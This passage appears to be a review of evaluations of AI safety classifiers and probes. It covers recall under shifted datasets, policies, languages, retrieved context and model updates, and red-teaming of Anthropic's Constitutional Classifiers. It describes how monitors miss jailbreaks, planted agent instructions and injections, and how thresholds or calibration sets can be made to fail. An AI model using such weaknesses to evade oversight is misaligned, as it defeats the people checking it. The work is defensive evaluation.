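| Remedy | Change on datasets left out, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier to hide an item's origin from a second classifier | +0.4 |
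| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight items by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight items by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign items | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Remove 22 shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

The most informative attempt was removing the directions that identify a dataset. This raised performance by 21 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset must therefore also carry some information about harm. Fomin notes that he did not try every setting, so a better-tuned version of one of these methods might help more.

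*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence because it tested probes on altered text. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in test prompts but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased them, false alarms fell to between 0% and 17%, so the probes were evidently responding to phrasing. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

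Wang and colleagues report an even larger fall in recall than Fomin does. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new items from those two datasets, but their recall was between 0% and 30.5% on HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% on AdvBench. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on new items from the training datasets, so a classifier could score highly there without understanding meaning.

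This test is harsher than Fomin's because it uses only one harmful dataset for training, which few developers would do. Fomin's probe was trained on many more sources and caught 90.8% of AdvBench. More varied training data probably explains much of the difference. Some developers also target this weakness directly. The Qwen Team, for example, trained on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

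When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether a prompt was harmful, the models recognised at least 96.5% of the HarmBench and AdvBench requests and wrongly flagged almost none of the ordinary prompts. The models therefore seem to contain the information needed for a better classifier, but the probes trained on their activations did not capture it.

Recall can stay high on unseen attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Its developers trained it without each of four attack families in turn, and average recall on the unseen family was 99.98%, with no false alarms. All four families have the same narrow goal, so what the detector learned from some probably carried over more easily to the others.

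But AdvGuard's harmless test prompts came from the same pool as its harmless training prompts, so a detector could do well on this test by recognising that pool and flagging everything else. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a stricter design that pairs unseen attacks with harmless prompts from another unseen dataset, chosen because they contain words typical of attacks.

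Fomin describes the limits of leave-one-dataset-out testing. The items are fixed, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifier handles an attacker who adapts to it. If the datasets were built the same way, the test will understate the drop in real use. If they don't resemble real traffic, it could overstate or understate the drop. The 79.4% for Mosscap is a better guide to performance on new data than the 99.5%, but it doesn't predict how well the classifier will do on any particular chatbot.

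### Existing guard models on the same data

Fomin also ran two of Meta's guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, on his benchmark. He didn't train them, so their training data may include some of the benchmark's datasets. The table shows their recall by type of attack, next to his own probe's recall at the same false positive rate. He trained the probe without the dataset he tested it on.

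| Type of attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe | Llama Guard 3 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Extraction attempts | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all plain harmful requests but fewer than a third of jailbreaks, so its overall recall would depend heavily on the mix of the two. It would catch about 91% of malicious prompts if 90% were plain requests and 10% were jailbreaks, but only about 36% if those proportions were reversed.

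Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Prompt Guard 2 as a detector of prompt injection and jailbreaks, so its 48.5% recall on jailbreaks is a more serious shortcoming than its 36.7% recall on plain harmful requests.

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and the probe caught 20.5%. This contradicts Fomin's conclusion that probes outperform existing guard models on indirect injections at equal false positive rates, although the conclusion holds for Llama Guard 3. The probe looks better in his comparison at its default threshold because that threshold allows a false positive rate of 6.8%.

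A general language model can also serve as a classifier if the operator tells it what to look for. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four sets of instructions and tested each on the same 10,054 prompts, which included both indirect injections and harmless text.

| Instructions to the model | Recall on indirect injections | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label the prompt safe or unsafe | 11.0% | 1.4% |
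| The same, with indirect injection named | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three worked examples added | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The 93.0% recall came with many false alarms, including on 91.1% of one set of harmless emails. But naming indirect injection in the instructions improved both measures, doubling recall and cutting the false positive rate by more than half. A published recall figure for a language model used in this way is of little use without the exact instructions.

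### Public prompts and newly written ones

Outsiders can't run a leave-one-dataset-out test on a finished guard model, but they can test it on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

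These figures are for accuracy, the share of all prompts classified correctly. The two groups have different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts, so recall could have changed by a different amount. The paper's counts are not fully consistent, but its results fit 800 harmful prompts among the 1,300 public ones and 135 among the 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the new prompts correctly. At most ten of those were harmless, so it caught 39 to 49 of the 135 harmful ones, a recall of 29% to 36%. By the same reasoning, its recall on the public prompts was about 90%. Its recall therefore fell by about as much as its accuracy.

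Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8% on the new prompts, almost entirely because that group contains so few harmless ones. Over the whole test, the model caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts and correctly passed 97.3% of harmless ones. If those two rates had been identical in both groups, its accuracy would still have fallen from 51% to 27%.

Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points either way for a sample of 145. For Qwen3Guard's 33.8%, the range is roughly 26% to 42%, still far below 91%. Granite Guardian's 6.5-point drop is too small to distinguish from chance. Young singles this model out for generalising best, but its recall was only about 50% on both groups, and it got a third of the harmless prompts wrong. Some of these errors occurred because the model answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it, which happened in 11.1% of cases.

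Young suggests that benchmark contamination may explain the large drops. Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, so a high score partly reflects memory. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove this, and the new prompts also differ from the public ones in ways other than being new.

A typical prompt from JailbreakBench, one of the public collections, is an open request for a phishing email. The new prompts are mostly framed as research, business or customer service. In one, a user writing a cybersecurity thesis asks how ransomware works. In another, a customer demands a full refund on a purchase made eight months ago. In a third, which Young seems to have counted as harmful, the user asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. Many guard models' policies would allow some of these requests. Young reports high agreement between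 annotators (0.89, where 1 is perfect), but this shows only that they applied the same standard.

Results on the public prompts suggest that difficulty matters a great deal. Across all the models, the share of harmful prompts allowed through was between 8% and 24% for the JailbreakBench categories but 46% for a public collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, even though those jailbreaks had been available for training for years.

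Harder prompts and a different definition of harm therefore probably explain much of Qwen3Guard's drop in recall, though contamination may well have contributed. A better experiment would use new prompts as blunt as those in JailbreakBench. If recall on them stayed near 90%, contamination would be an unlikely explanation.

### A detector that scored 1.000 and then 0.000

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme result of this kind in *GuardNet*. They tested a detector made by the security company Protect AI, which scored an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for them and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, the 200 plain requests from JailbreakBench. They say the 50 prompts overlap with public data, and they take the results as evidence of memorisation and of a complete failure to generalise to attacks published after the detector's release.

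A simpler explanation is that JBB-Behaviors falls outside the detector's scope. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that the detector looks for prompt injections and does not detect jailbreaks, and JBB-Behaviors contains neither. Half of its items are plain harmful requests and half are harmless ones. A request for a phishing email doesn't try to override the model's instructions, so a prompt injection detector is right to let it pass.

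Fomin's results support this reading. He ran the same detector on AdvBench and HarmBench, and it caught 0.0% of their plain harmful requests. AdvBench appeared in 2023, before this version of the detector, so the age of the prompts can't explain the misses. In the same test, the detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and all password extraction attempts, with a false positive rate of 4.2%. These detections include kinds of attack that its developer doesn't promise to cover.

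Neves and colleagues present the score of 0.000 as the best F1 over all thresholds, but flagging every item in a set that is half harmful gives an F1 of 0.667. The score must therefore come from a fixed threshold or a limited range of thresholds. Their own detector, GuardNet, caught 85% of the harmful requests in the same set but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones. Its F1 was 0.714, only slightly better than flagging everything.

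Memorisation could still be a reason for the detector's perfect score on the 50 prompts. Protect AI trained the detector on public datasets, and a language model asked to write attacks may well reproduce familiar ones. The fall to zero on the second set is almost no evidence either way, because that set tests a different task.

Fomin's figures for indirect injection are more troubling for Protect AI, since its detector is designed to catch injections. The company reports a recall of 99.74% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used in training, but Fomin measured 8.0% on injections hidden in emails, code and other material. Protect AI's sample code cuts off each input after 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and many of the injections in Fomin's benchmark come at the end of the text. If he kept that setting, some of the attacks the detector missed may have been cut from its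 input.

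## Experiments that change the definition of harm, the language, the context or the model

A dataset left out of training usually differs from the others in topic, style, length and definition of harm, so a fall in recall could come from any of these. Other experiments try to change one condition at a time, and the best of them run the same prompts before and after the change.

### The definition of harm

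In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers against more than 1,000 rules. They used GPT-4o to help extract the rules from over 150 written policies in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. They prompted language models with little or no safety training to write texts that break a given rule, then used another prompt to turn these into safe texts on the same topic. About half the texts are therefore harmful, and the labels are right only if the models followed their instructions.

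The main results table gives F1 first and recall second in every cell. These are the recall figures for six classifiers in five of the twelve columns:

| Classifier | Online communities | Cybersecurity | Finance | GDPR (EU data protection law) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.0% | 86.2% | 82.8% | 60.2% | 53.4% |
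| Llama Guard 4 | 60.3% | 75.9% | 60.6% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 3.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Azure Content Safety | 10.7% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI's TextMod API | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Four of the six classifiers caught almost none of the violations of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The test items cover practices the Act bans, such as subliminal manipulation, and lesser risks, such as bias in insurance. Only Llama Guard 4's result shows a strong effect of the domain. Azure's product never caught more than 13.2% in any column and OpenAI's never more than 7.1%, so their low scores on the AI Act are weak evidence that violations of this law are especially hard for them to detect.

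Even high recall on these items doesn't show that a classifier can tell the harmful texts from the safe ones, which discuss the same subjects. Flagging every item in an evenly split set gives an F1 of 66.7, and the best F1 on the AI Act, from Granite Guardian 3B, was only 67.9. In law, Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall of all 19 classifiers (86.6%), but its F1 was only 62.2 and would have been higher if it had flagged every item.

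A newer version of a classifier can also have lower recall in some domains. Across versions 1 to 4 of Llama Guard's main models, recall on the rules of online communities rose from 27.6% to 49.0%, 52.2% and then 60.3%. Recall on the GDPR items rose from 9.8% to 60.2%, then fell to 24.5% and 3.4%. An operator who replaced version 2 with version 4 would have caught more violations on social media but very few data protection violations.

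A near-zero score may mean that a classifier fails at its task, or that it was tested on a task it wasn't built for. Comparing the test's rules with the classifier's policy shows which. Instagram's rules are a fairer test of Llama Guard than the AI Act, because Meta wrote both the rules and the classifier's policy. On those rules, Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of 0.605 over 23 categories. Across all the classifiers, the average F1 on Instagram was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. Much of that difference may be because hate speech is a standard category for guard models and false identity probably isn't.

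The texts also differ between domains, so some may be harder to classify. Labeling the same texts under two policies would be a cleaner experiment, and Tuzhykov's results for Tuteliq Detect allow this comparison on a small scale.

### A clause missing from the training data

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, added one clause to a policy, under which an assistant that agrees to help with a harmful request breaks the policy even if its reply contains nothing harmful. For example, a bare promise to help plan a burglary would be a violation. GPT-5-Nano labelled prompt-answer pairs from two public datasets under the new policy. Its labels agreed fairly well with the datasets' human labels, scoring 0.84 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

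Two of the classifiers tested, Llama Guard 3 and Beaver, were trained only on labels for harmful content. On one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, their recall was about twelve percentage points lower for the added clause than for the clauses their training covered. A third classifier, WildGuard, was trained on the added clause and caught 91% of violations of it. That result makes it less likely that the violations were simply hard to recognise, although the three classifiers also differ in other ways.

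Sandoval and Topcu then trained small probes on each classifier's internal activations to estimate when its verdict conflicted with the policy, and reversed the verdicts that were probably wrong. On PKU-SafeRLHF, recall on the added clause rose to within 1.8 points of recall on the familiar clauses, although WildGuard gained almost nothing. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver therefore already represented much of the information needed to apply the clause, but their training had not taught them to flag replies that violated it. On the second dataset, recall also rose, but a gap remained.

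The twelve-point loss is small compared with the near-zero scores on the AI Act. The classifiers' input also included the harmful request that the assistant had agreed to, which may have helped. Adding a clause close to the old policy probably reduces recall less than adding a new subject does.

### Harm that depends on who gave the instruction

Some AI systems act as agents, sending email, moving money or editing files for a user. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on two sets of agent tasks. On a curated set of 60 proposed actions, such as calls to a payment tool, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted actions. The second set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to plant instructions in an agent's work. Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the 35 planted instructions and 10% of the 97 ordinary user tasks.

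The false positive rates are nearly equal, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the gap. But the second set has only 35 instructions, so the 54% (19 instructions) has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Neither set contains ordinary harmful chat, so the 85% is not a baseline for Llama Guard 3's usual performance.

Ray attributes the lower figure to a list of content harms that only partly fits violations by agents. Another likely cause is that the classifier received only the text of the instruction, not who wrote it. Whether a request to send money is harmful depends on whether the user made it or an attacker planted it.

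In a separate test, Ray made 123 pairs of examples with the same action and wording, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted material. A classifier that sees only the action can do no better than 50% at picking the unauthorised version. A language model with 3 billion parameters that also saw the source scored 56.1%, counting ties as half, and one with 7 billion scored 96.7%.

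### Language

A controlled comparison of languages would translate the same items, run the same classifier on them and report recall and the false positive rate for each language. Published comparisons usually skip at least one of these steps. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4's recall fell from 69% on English answers to 43% on answers in seven other languages, but its false positive rate also fell, from 11% to 3%.

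Much of that loss may come from the threshold. Suppose the classifier's scores for harmful and for harmless answers each follow a bell curve of the same width. Given the reported figures, the centres of the two curves would be 1.72 standard deviations apart in English and 1.70 apart in the other languages. The classifier would then be almost as good at telling harmful from harmless answers in the other languages as in English, and a lower threshold for those languages would restore most of the lost recall. This is only a possibility, because real scores may not follow these curves and Meta doesn't say whether the items are translations of one another.

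A low false positive rate can hide low recall, since a classifier that flags very little rarely raises a false alarm. *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual guard models, therefore highlights low false positive rates only for models with a recall of at least 50%.

Poor translation could also explain any gap in recall between languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a multilingual classifier whose developers tested it on machine translations of six English test sets. If a translation turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the classifier is right to let it through, but the test counts a miss. Such label errors are likely to be worse in languages with less text for training translation systems. Researchers could check for them by translating the items back into English and testing again. If recall is also lower on those than on the original English, the translation is probably at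 fault.

PolyGuardPrompts, which is separate from Kang and colleagues' similarly named benchmark, combines human-verified translations with real conversations in several languages, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). Even verified translations may be easier to classify than real messages, because people writing in their own language use slang and mix languages in ways that translated English prompts don't reflect.

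Averages over languages are another weak point, because two averages can match even if recall in one language is very poor. The smaller HaloGuard model scored an F1 of 86.1 both on PolyGuardPrompts and on its developers' own multilingual test, and *HaloGuard 1.0* presents this match as reassuring.

*MrGuard* (2025) measures how often a classifier gives a prompt the same label in English and in another language. A classifier that misses every harmful prompt in both languages is perfectly consistent on those prompts, so this score doesn't measure recall. The developers also report that performance on languages outside the training data fell less for their own classifier than for competing ones. This fits the pattern from the tests that left out whole datasets, but the developers had an interest in the result.

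In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), English was the least safe language for 19 to 22 of 61 model configurations, depending on the statistical set-up. The study is about the safety of language models, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

The language of the written policy can also matter. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a team from Mozilla wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask and had people check the Farsi translations. Three chatbots answered the questions in English and Farsi. Three classifiers then judged each answer against both the English and Farsi versions of the same policy.

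This last comparison is well controlled because only the language of the policy changed. Scores from the classifier Glider changed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36% to 53% of answers, depending on the chatbot. Scores from another classifier, FlowJudge, changed that much for at most 3.3% of answers. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict on 10% to 21% of answers. The team ran Glider only once, so some of its changes may be random variation.

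The comparison between English and Farsi answers is weaker, since the chatbots wrote different answers in each language. FlowJudge was more lenient than the human annotator in both languages, and more so in Farsi. For Mistral Small's answers, its average score was 1.18 points above the annotator's in Farsi and 0.43 points above in English. A lenient classifier misses more violations, but the team's data contain far too few violations to measure recall in either language. The single annotator judged seven of the 180 answers to break the policy, five in Farsi and two in English.

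### Context

Many chatbots look up documents related to a user's question and add them to the prompt. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether such documents change a classifier's verdict. They ran 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks through five models: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's two general-purpose gpt-oss models, instructed to act as classifiers. They then ran each query again with five Wikipedia passages attached, which left the correct verdict unchanged because the query was still harmful.

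The verdict flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across the models. Because every query was harmful, each flip either added a miss or removed one:

change in false negative rate = flip rate × (share of flips for the worse − share for the better).

On average, 72% of a model's flipped verdicts were for the worse, and the false negative rate rose by 7.3 points. Llama Guard 4 changed the most. Its verdict flipped on 24% of queries, and about 90% of those flips were for the worse, which implies a loss of about 19 points of recall. The other four models lost about four points of recall on average.

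A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. For Llama Guard 4, though, the share of flips for the worse rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. Random passages caused fewer flips than relevant ones for three models, but more for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more for Llama Guard 2.

She and colleagues also tested 1,569 safe queries, chosen because they sound dangerous. The verdict flipped on about 14% of these, but only a third of those flips created false alarms, so false alarms fell overall. The passages therefore pushed the classifiers towards the verdict "safe" whether or not the query was harmful, much as a higher threshold would. Lowering the threshold may recover part of the lost recall, but the study doesn't compare recall at equal false positive rates.

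Two simple remedies did little. Having the larger gpt-oss model reason more cut its flip rate on queries by about half a percentage point. Instructing the models to ignore the retrieved documents reduced flips on queries for three of the five, but made a larger share of the remaining flips harmful for four of the five. An operator could instead show the classifier only the user's query, as in this experiment's baseline, but would then need to check the documents separately, because attackers can hide instructions in them.

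Extra context can also help. In Kang and colleagues' tests, 12 of 14 classifiers had a higher F1 on conversations about code than on single messages about code, and 13 of 14 did for cybersecurity. The conversations gradually revealed what the user wanted, which a Wikipedia passage doesn't do. This comparison is less controlled than the one with retrieved documents because the conversations and single messages were different items.

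In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes for Gemini did worse on inputs much longer than those in training. One plausible reason is dilution. If a probe averages activations over the whole input, a harmful passage of 200 tokens makes up half of a 400-token prompt but only 1% of a 20,000-token one. Kramár and colleagues tried probe designs that combine the signals from individual tokens in new ways. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that the findings informed the probes Google uses in Gemini.

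### Updates to the underlying model

Updating a chatbot can change the activations that a probe reads, but it doesn't change a guard model that reads text, because the guard model has its own weights. Shire and Kim measured the effect of replacing the chatbot's model while keeping the old probe and its threshold.

They trained each probe on activations from the old model and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Then they ran the same test prompts through the new model. They made 18 such comparisons, covering 16 updates between public models.

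The only large loss of recall, from 73.8% to 36.5%, came with the update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The false positive rate also fell, to about a twentieth of its previous value, and AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

AUC misses this failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update changes every score by the same amount c, then

AUC = P(harmful score + c > harmless score + c) = P(harmful score > harmless score),

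which doesn't contain c. Recall and the false positive rate do depend on c, because the threshold T stays where it was:

- recall = P(harmful score + c ≥ T)
- false positive rate = P(harmless score + c ≥ T)

For example, suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow bell curves with means of 0 and 2.96, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 74% of harmful ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, the same threshold flags 0.04% of harmless prompts and 36% of harmful ones, while AUC stays at 0.98. The Mistral update had a similar effect.

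Scores can also increase. After the update from the base version of Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-trained version, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and recall on the same dataset from 39.6% to 79.1%, while AUC fell by less than 0.006. An operator would notice so many more false alarms, but a loss of recall is easier to overlook because it brings fewer flags and complaints.

Rising false alarms were the more common result. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. Recall rose in all ten, and nine of them were updates from base models, which few operators would deploy to users. Shire and Kim ran the comparisons in two groups of nine. In the second group, mostly updates from one instruction-trained model to the next, the false positive rate stayed between half and twice its old value in six of the nine. The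 two groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not be the reason for the difference.

Safety training may disturb a probe more than other training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model for 25 steps on general instructions and, separately, on a safety dataset. At the worst-affected layer, the false positive rate reached 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training.

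A check based on AUC flagged none of the 18 updates. A better check runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and estimates the new false positive rate from the mean and spread of their scores. In a wider test across the layers of several models, the second check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2% for the AUC check. It wrongly flagged about 10% of the other cases.

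The operator can then set a new threshold on the same harmless prompts, with no new labels. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the false positive rate returned to within about 2% of its target. Recall doesn't necessarily recover, and after the update to the instruction-trained Mistral model it was 35.1% at the new threshold, compared with 39.6% originally. The stored prompts also need protection. When the researchers added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, the new threshold was so high that recall fell below 2%.

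Shire and Kim built all the probes themselves and make no claims about deployed systems. An operator could avoid most of the problem by resetting the threshold after every update.

The table sets the size of each change beside what the researchers held constant.

| Condition changed | Measured change | Held constant | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy domain (Kang and colleagues) | Llama Guard 4's recall: 76% on cybersecurity, 4% on the EU AI Act | Classifier and method of writing items | Moderate: very large gap, but different, machine-written items |
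| Clause absent from training (Sandoval and Topcu) | Recall about 12 points lower than on familiar clauses | Classifier, dataset and labelling model | Moderate: two classifiers, with a third trained on the clause for comparison |
| Type of agent task (Ray) | Llama Guard 3's recall: 85% on curated actions, 54% on planted instructions | Classifier; false positive rate nearly equal | Weak: 35 planted instructions, and no information about their source |
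| Language of the text (Meta) | Llama Guard 4's recall: 69% in English, 43% in seven other languages | Classifier | Weak: false positive rate also fell, and items may differ |
| Language of the policy (Mozilla team) | Large score changes on 0% to 53% of answers, depending on classifier and chatbot | Answers and meaning of the policy | Moderate for inconsistency, none for recall |
| Retrieved documents added (She and colleagues) | False negative rate up 7.3 points on average, about 19 for Llama Guard 4 | Queries, classifiers and correct verdicts | Strong for these five models |
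| Underlying model updated (Shire and Kim) | Recall from 74% to 37% in the worst of 18 comparisons; higher recall and more false alarms in ten | Prompts, probe and threshold | Strong that thresholds can fail; weak on how often deployed probes lose recall |

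## Tests in which people or programs try to evade the classifier

An attacker can choose how to change a prompt by watching what the classifier misses, whereas a researcher who translates a prompt or attaches a document to it doesn't choose the change that way. Suppose a classifier catches 95 of the 100 attacks on a list. Someone who tries all 100 will find the five that work and can use them for the next 1,000 requests. Recall is 95% on the list, but it could be close to zero on the 1,000 requests if the five attacks also work for other questions.

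### Three test designs

The easiest test to run uses a fixed attack set, a list of attacks that the tester runs through the classifier. The jailbreaks in BELLS are an example. Fixed sets are useful for comparing versions of a classifier, since every version gets the same items. Llama Guard 3 caught only 29% of the jailbreaks in Fomin's public datasets, although nobody had adapted them to beat it. A low score like this is stronger evidence of weakness than a high score is of robustness, because attacks adapted to the classifier might evade it more often.

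In paid human testing, often called red-teaming, a company offers money to people who can get forbidden answers out of a guarded model. This shows whether anyone succeeded, how long they took and how much they obtained, but it doesn't produce a recall figure.

In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the input based on how the classifier responds. Human testers usually do this, but a program can make far more attempts. The success rate depends on how many attempts the tester allows and how much the attacker can see, so it is hard to interpret without knowing both.

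Constitutional Classifiers, the guard models that Anthropic uses to stop Claude from helping with weapons of mass destruction, have undergone all three kinds of test.

### The automated test

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a system with two classifiers. One reads the user's message and the other reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it, so the system can stop an answer midway. Language models generated the training data from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and forbidden.

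For the automated test, Anthropic built attacks meant to get a model to answer ten questions about chemical weapons. It dropped any attack that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the total as 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

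The 4.4% is the failure rate of the whole system, including Claude's own refusals. The share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifiers stopped is

(86 − 4.4) / 86 = 94.9%.

The classifiers' recall is the share of all 10,000 attacks that they flagged, since every attack asks for something harmful. Neither figure is this share, because neither depends on whether the classifiers also flagged the 14% of attacks that Claude stopped on its own. Recall could be anywhere from about 82%, if they flagged none of that 14%, to about 96%, if they flagged all of it.

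Anthropic has used "95%" for two quantities. In 2025, it wrote that Claude with classifiers refused over 95% of attempts, including those Claude itself refused. In a later summary, it wrote that the classifiers blocked 95% of attacks that might otherwise get past Claude's training. These quantities are close only because Claude alone stopped so few attempts. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of queries from human testers, 14% succeeded against Claude alone and 0.5% succeeded with both classifiers. Claude and the classifiers together therefore blocked 99.5% of attempts, but the classifiers stopped only about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

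Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms. This may inflate the result slightly, but tuning two thresholds leaves little room to overfit thousands of attacks.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

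### Two human tests

The first human test used an earlier prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws, and 183 of them actively participated. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

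The testers spent over 3,000 hours on the task in two months. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, but it relies partly on their own reports. None of their 113 submissions answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six, so the prototype could clearly be evaded. More than 30 submissions answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

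The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The test is good evidence that a very strict system can resist skilled people trying to evade it for a long time, but a chatbot that refuses this often would be impractical to offer to the public.

The classifier flagged the harmful answers in one submission that at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Those answers would count as detected in a recall calculation.

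In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their strategies universal and another borderline. All 339 had got past the classifiers on the first question, so the participant count seems to leave out people who failed at the start.

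Anthropic argues that the conditions favoured the attackers. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of patching weaknesses as they appeared.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is similar to finding one in 3,700 hours. If testers found them at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still have a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours.

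### What Anthropic claimed from these tests

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) argues that the classifiers and several other measures meet the company's own standard for models that might help someone make such weapons. It mainly claims that universal jailbreaks have become much harder to find, and doesn't say what share of misuse the classifiers catch.

The report estimates that the four successful participants in the public test each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. It also argues that answers obtained through jailbreaks are less detailed. The successful answers scored on average about 69% as high as answers from a model without safeguards across the eight questions, although they scored higher on one question. Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they might have obtained more detail by continuing.

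The report also gives results on fixed test sets, where an item counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the answer. Near-final classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 known jailbreak variants on biology questions, but only 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Anthropic didn't expect to block all of WMDP, because the set's creators left out the most dangerous questions. The previous system blocked 93.1% of attacks saved from earlier human testing, and the new one blocked 98.3%. But the testers had aimed those attacks at an early version, so the higher score doesn't show how well the new system would block people trying to evade it.

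Anthropic warns that its production classifiers may be less robust than the ones in the large human tests, because they are smaller and aim for a lower false-alarm rate. It still forecasts that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. That forecast depends on how often people publish jailbreaks and how quickly the company fixes them, neither of which the public test measured.

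Anthropic tested its method of fixing weaknesses by training a classifier on machine-written variations of older attacks. This cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, though deployment could take days. However, the later attacks had already been collected, so their writers had no chance to respond to the fix.

### The older design, tested again

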